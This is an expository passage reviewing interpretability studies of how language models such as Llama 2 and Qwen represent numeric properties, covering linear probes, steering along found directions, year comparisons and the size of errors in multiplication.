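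Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, fitted probes for six numeric properties, using 1,000 well-known people or places for each. The probes took as input the hidden state at the last token of the name, about 30 percent of the way through the network, and predicted the number that the model gave as its answer, whether or not it was correct. Heinzerling and Inui used partial least squares, the supervised method that AlQuabeh and colleagues also used, to find a few directions that predict this number.

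In Llama 2 13B, seven such directions predicted birth years with an R² of 0.91 and death years with an R² of 0.84. R² was about 0.8 for latitude, longitude and population, but only 0.43 for elevation. When the researchers shuffled the answers among the names, the method no longer found a useful direction.

These probes are much less precise than those for written numbers. With an R² of 0.91, the typical error is 30 percent of the standard deviation, which would be 30 years for a sample of birth years with a standard deviation of 100 years. This is about the precision one would expect from knowing the period in which a person lived.

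### Moving Karl Popper's birth year

To test whether the directions affect the answer, Heinzerling and Inui pushed the hidden states along one of them at a time, over five layers and up to four tokens around the name. These are some of Llama 2 13B's answers for Karl Popper, where a push of 1 or −1 is the strongest they used:

| Push | Answer with direction 1 | Answer with direction 5 |
|---|---|---|
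| −1.0 | 1815 | 1880 |
| −0.4 | 1619 | 1882 |
| 0 | 1902 | 1902 |
| 0.2 | 1902 | 1929 |
| 0.3 | 1929 | 1929 |
| 0.5 | 1932 | 1964 |
| 1.0 | 1941 | 2012 |

Positive pushes make the year later and negative pushes make it earlier, but the answer changes in jumps. Along direction 1, it stays at 1902 up to a push of 0.2 and then moves by 27 years. No push in these results makes the model answer 1915. Direction 1 fits the birth years best, but direction 5 changes the answer more steadily.

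The jumps were much larger for populations. The first small push towards a larger population changed the answer for the German town of Zittau from 40,000 to 10 million, and stronger pushes gave 1.3 billion and then 7.5 billion. Heinzerling and Inui suspect that the model tends to output figures that are common in its training text, such as the populations of China and the world.

A rank correlation measured how consistently stronger pushes along a direction led to larger answers, averaged over 100 people or places not used to find the directions. It was 0.84 for birth years, 0.65 for population, 0.55 for longitude and 0.88 for elevation, even though elevation was by far the hardest property for a probe to read. A probe's quality is therefore a poor guide to how well its direction steers the model.

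A direction that raises answers might represent larger numbers in general rather than a specific property. To check this, the researchers pushed along the direction for one property while asking about another. In Llama 2 7B, the average correlation was 0.65 for the intended property and 0.53 for the others, so most of the effect was not specific. The difference was larger in the 13B model, where the correlations were 0.85 and 0.58. Some overlap is reasonable, because someone born later will usually die later. But much of what looks like a birth-year direction seems to be a general direction for larger or smaller answers, especially in the smaller model. Zhu and colleagues' pushes on sums could have worked the same way.

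### Comparing two remembered years

In *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning*, El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues (2024) tested whether models use these directions to answer questions such as "Was Cristiano born before Messi?" They first asked Llama 3 8B for each person's birth year and kept only the people whose year it gave correctly. The model then answered at most about 76 percent of the comparisons correctly, so it often failed to compare years it could state, much as Yuchi and colleagues' models failed to compare numbers that their hidden states contained. Results for death years were similar. For latitudes, the best of ten prompts gave 56 percent accuracy, little better than guessing.

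Five directions were enough to predict each of the three properties with an R² above 0.8. The researchers then pushed the hidden state at the second name along the strongest direction and counted how many yes/no answers flipped. This flipped clearly more answers than a push in a random direction for birth and death years, but the difference was much smaller for latitudes. The birth-year result also held in Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B.

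Their count includes every changed answer, whether or not the new birth year justifies the change. Suppose the model is asked whether Cristiano, born in 1985, was born before Messi, born in 1987. Moving Messi's birth year to 1980 should change the answer from yes to no, while moving it to 2020 should leave it as yes. A test that predicted the answer for each move would show whether the model treats the direction as time. The number of changed answers shows only that the direction affects the comparison more than a random one does.

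The pushes worked only in about the first half of the layers. In Mistral, the effect peaked around layer 11 and disappeared by about layer 16. By then the model has probably passed on the information it uses from the name, as it does with the digits in addition.

A model can also store the same quantity in more than one form. Van Adrichem and colleagues studied the current year, which a model normally has to infer from its training. When they put a different year in the instructions, the model named that year in 94.6 percent of 351 cases, but the point at which its verbs changed from past to present or future tense moved to that year in only 1.7 percent. A direction that controls one of these behaviours may therefore have no effect on the other.

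### How far off wrong products are

Multiplication problems can test whether a model's wrong answers are still close to the correct value. In an October 2026 study, Bolton and colleagues gave small models 16,991 multiplication problems, ranging from one digit times one digit to three digits times four. Qwen3.5-2B got 56.4 percent right, and its wrong answers were off by only 1.1 percent on average.

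Such small errors suggest that the model estimates the size of the product even when it gets some digits wrong, but they would also occur if most mistakes were in the later digits. For example, the product of 47 and 83 is 3,901. If a model gets only the tens digit wrong and writes 3,921, it is off by 0.5 percent, and the same mistake in a six-digit product would be a much smaller percentage error. Qwen made 3,542 errors in the tens digit. Mistakes in the two highest columns were usually small as well, since 64 percent of the wrong digits in the ten-thousands column and 85 percent in the hundred-thousands column were off by one.

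A logarithmic number direction would suit estimating products, because adding the logarithms of two numbers gives the logarithm of their product. But the direction would have to be very precise to explain Qwen's accuracy. If a model could read each number only as accurately as Yuchi and colleagues' probe did on Mistral, the product would typically be off by about 3 percent, roughly three times Qwen's average error. Bolton and colleagues examined only the answers, so whether Qwen multiplies by adding logarithms is untested.
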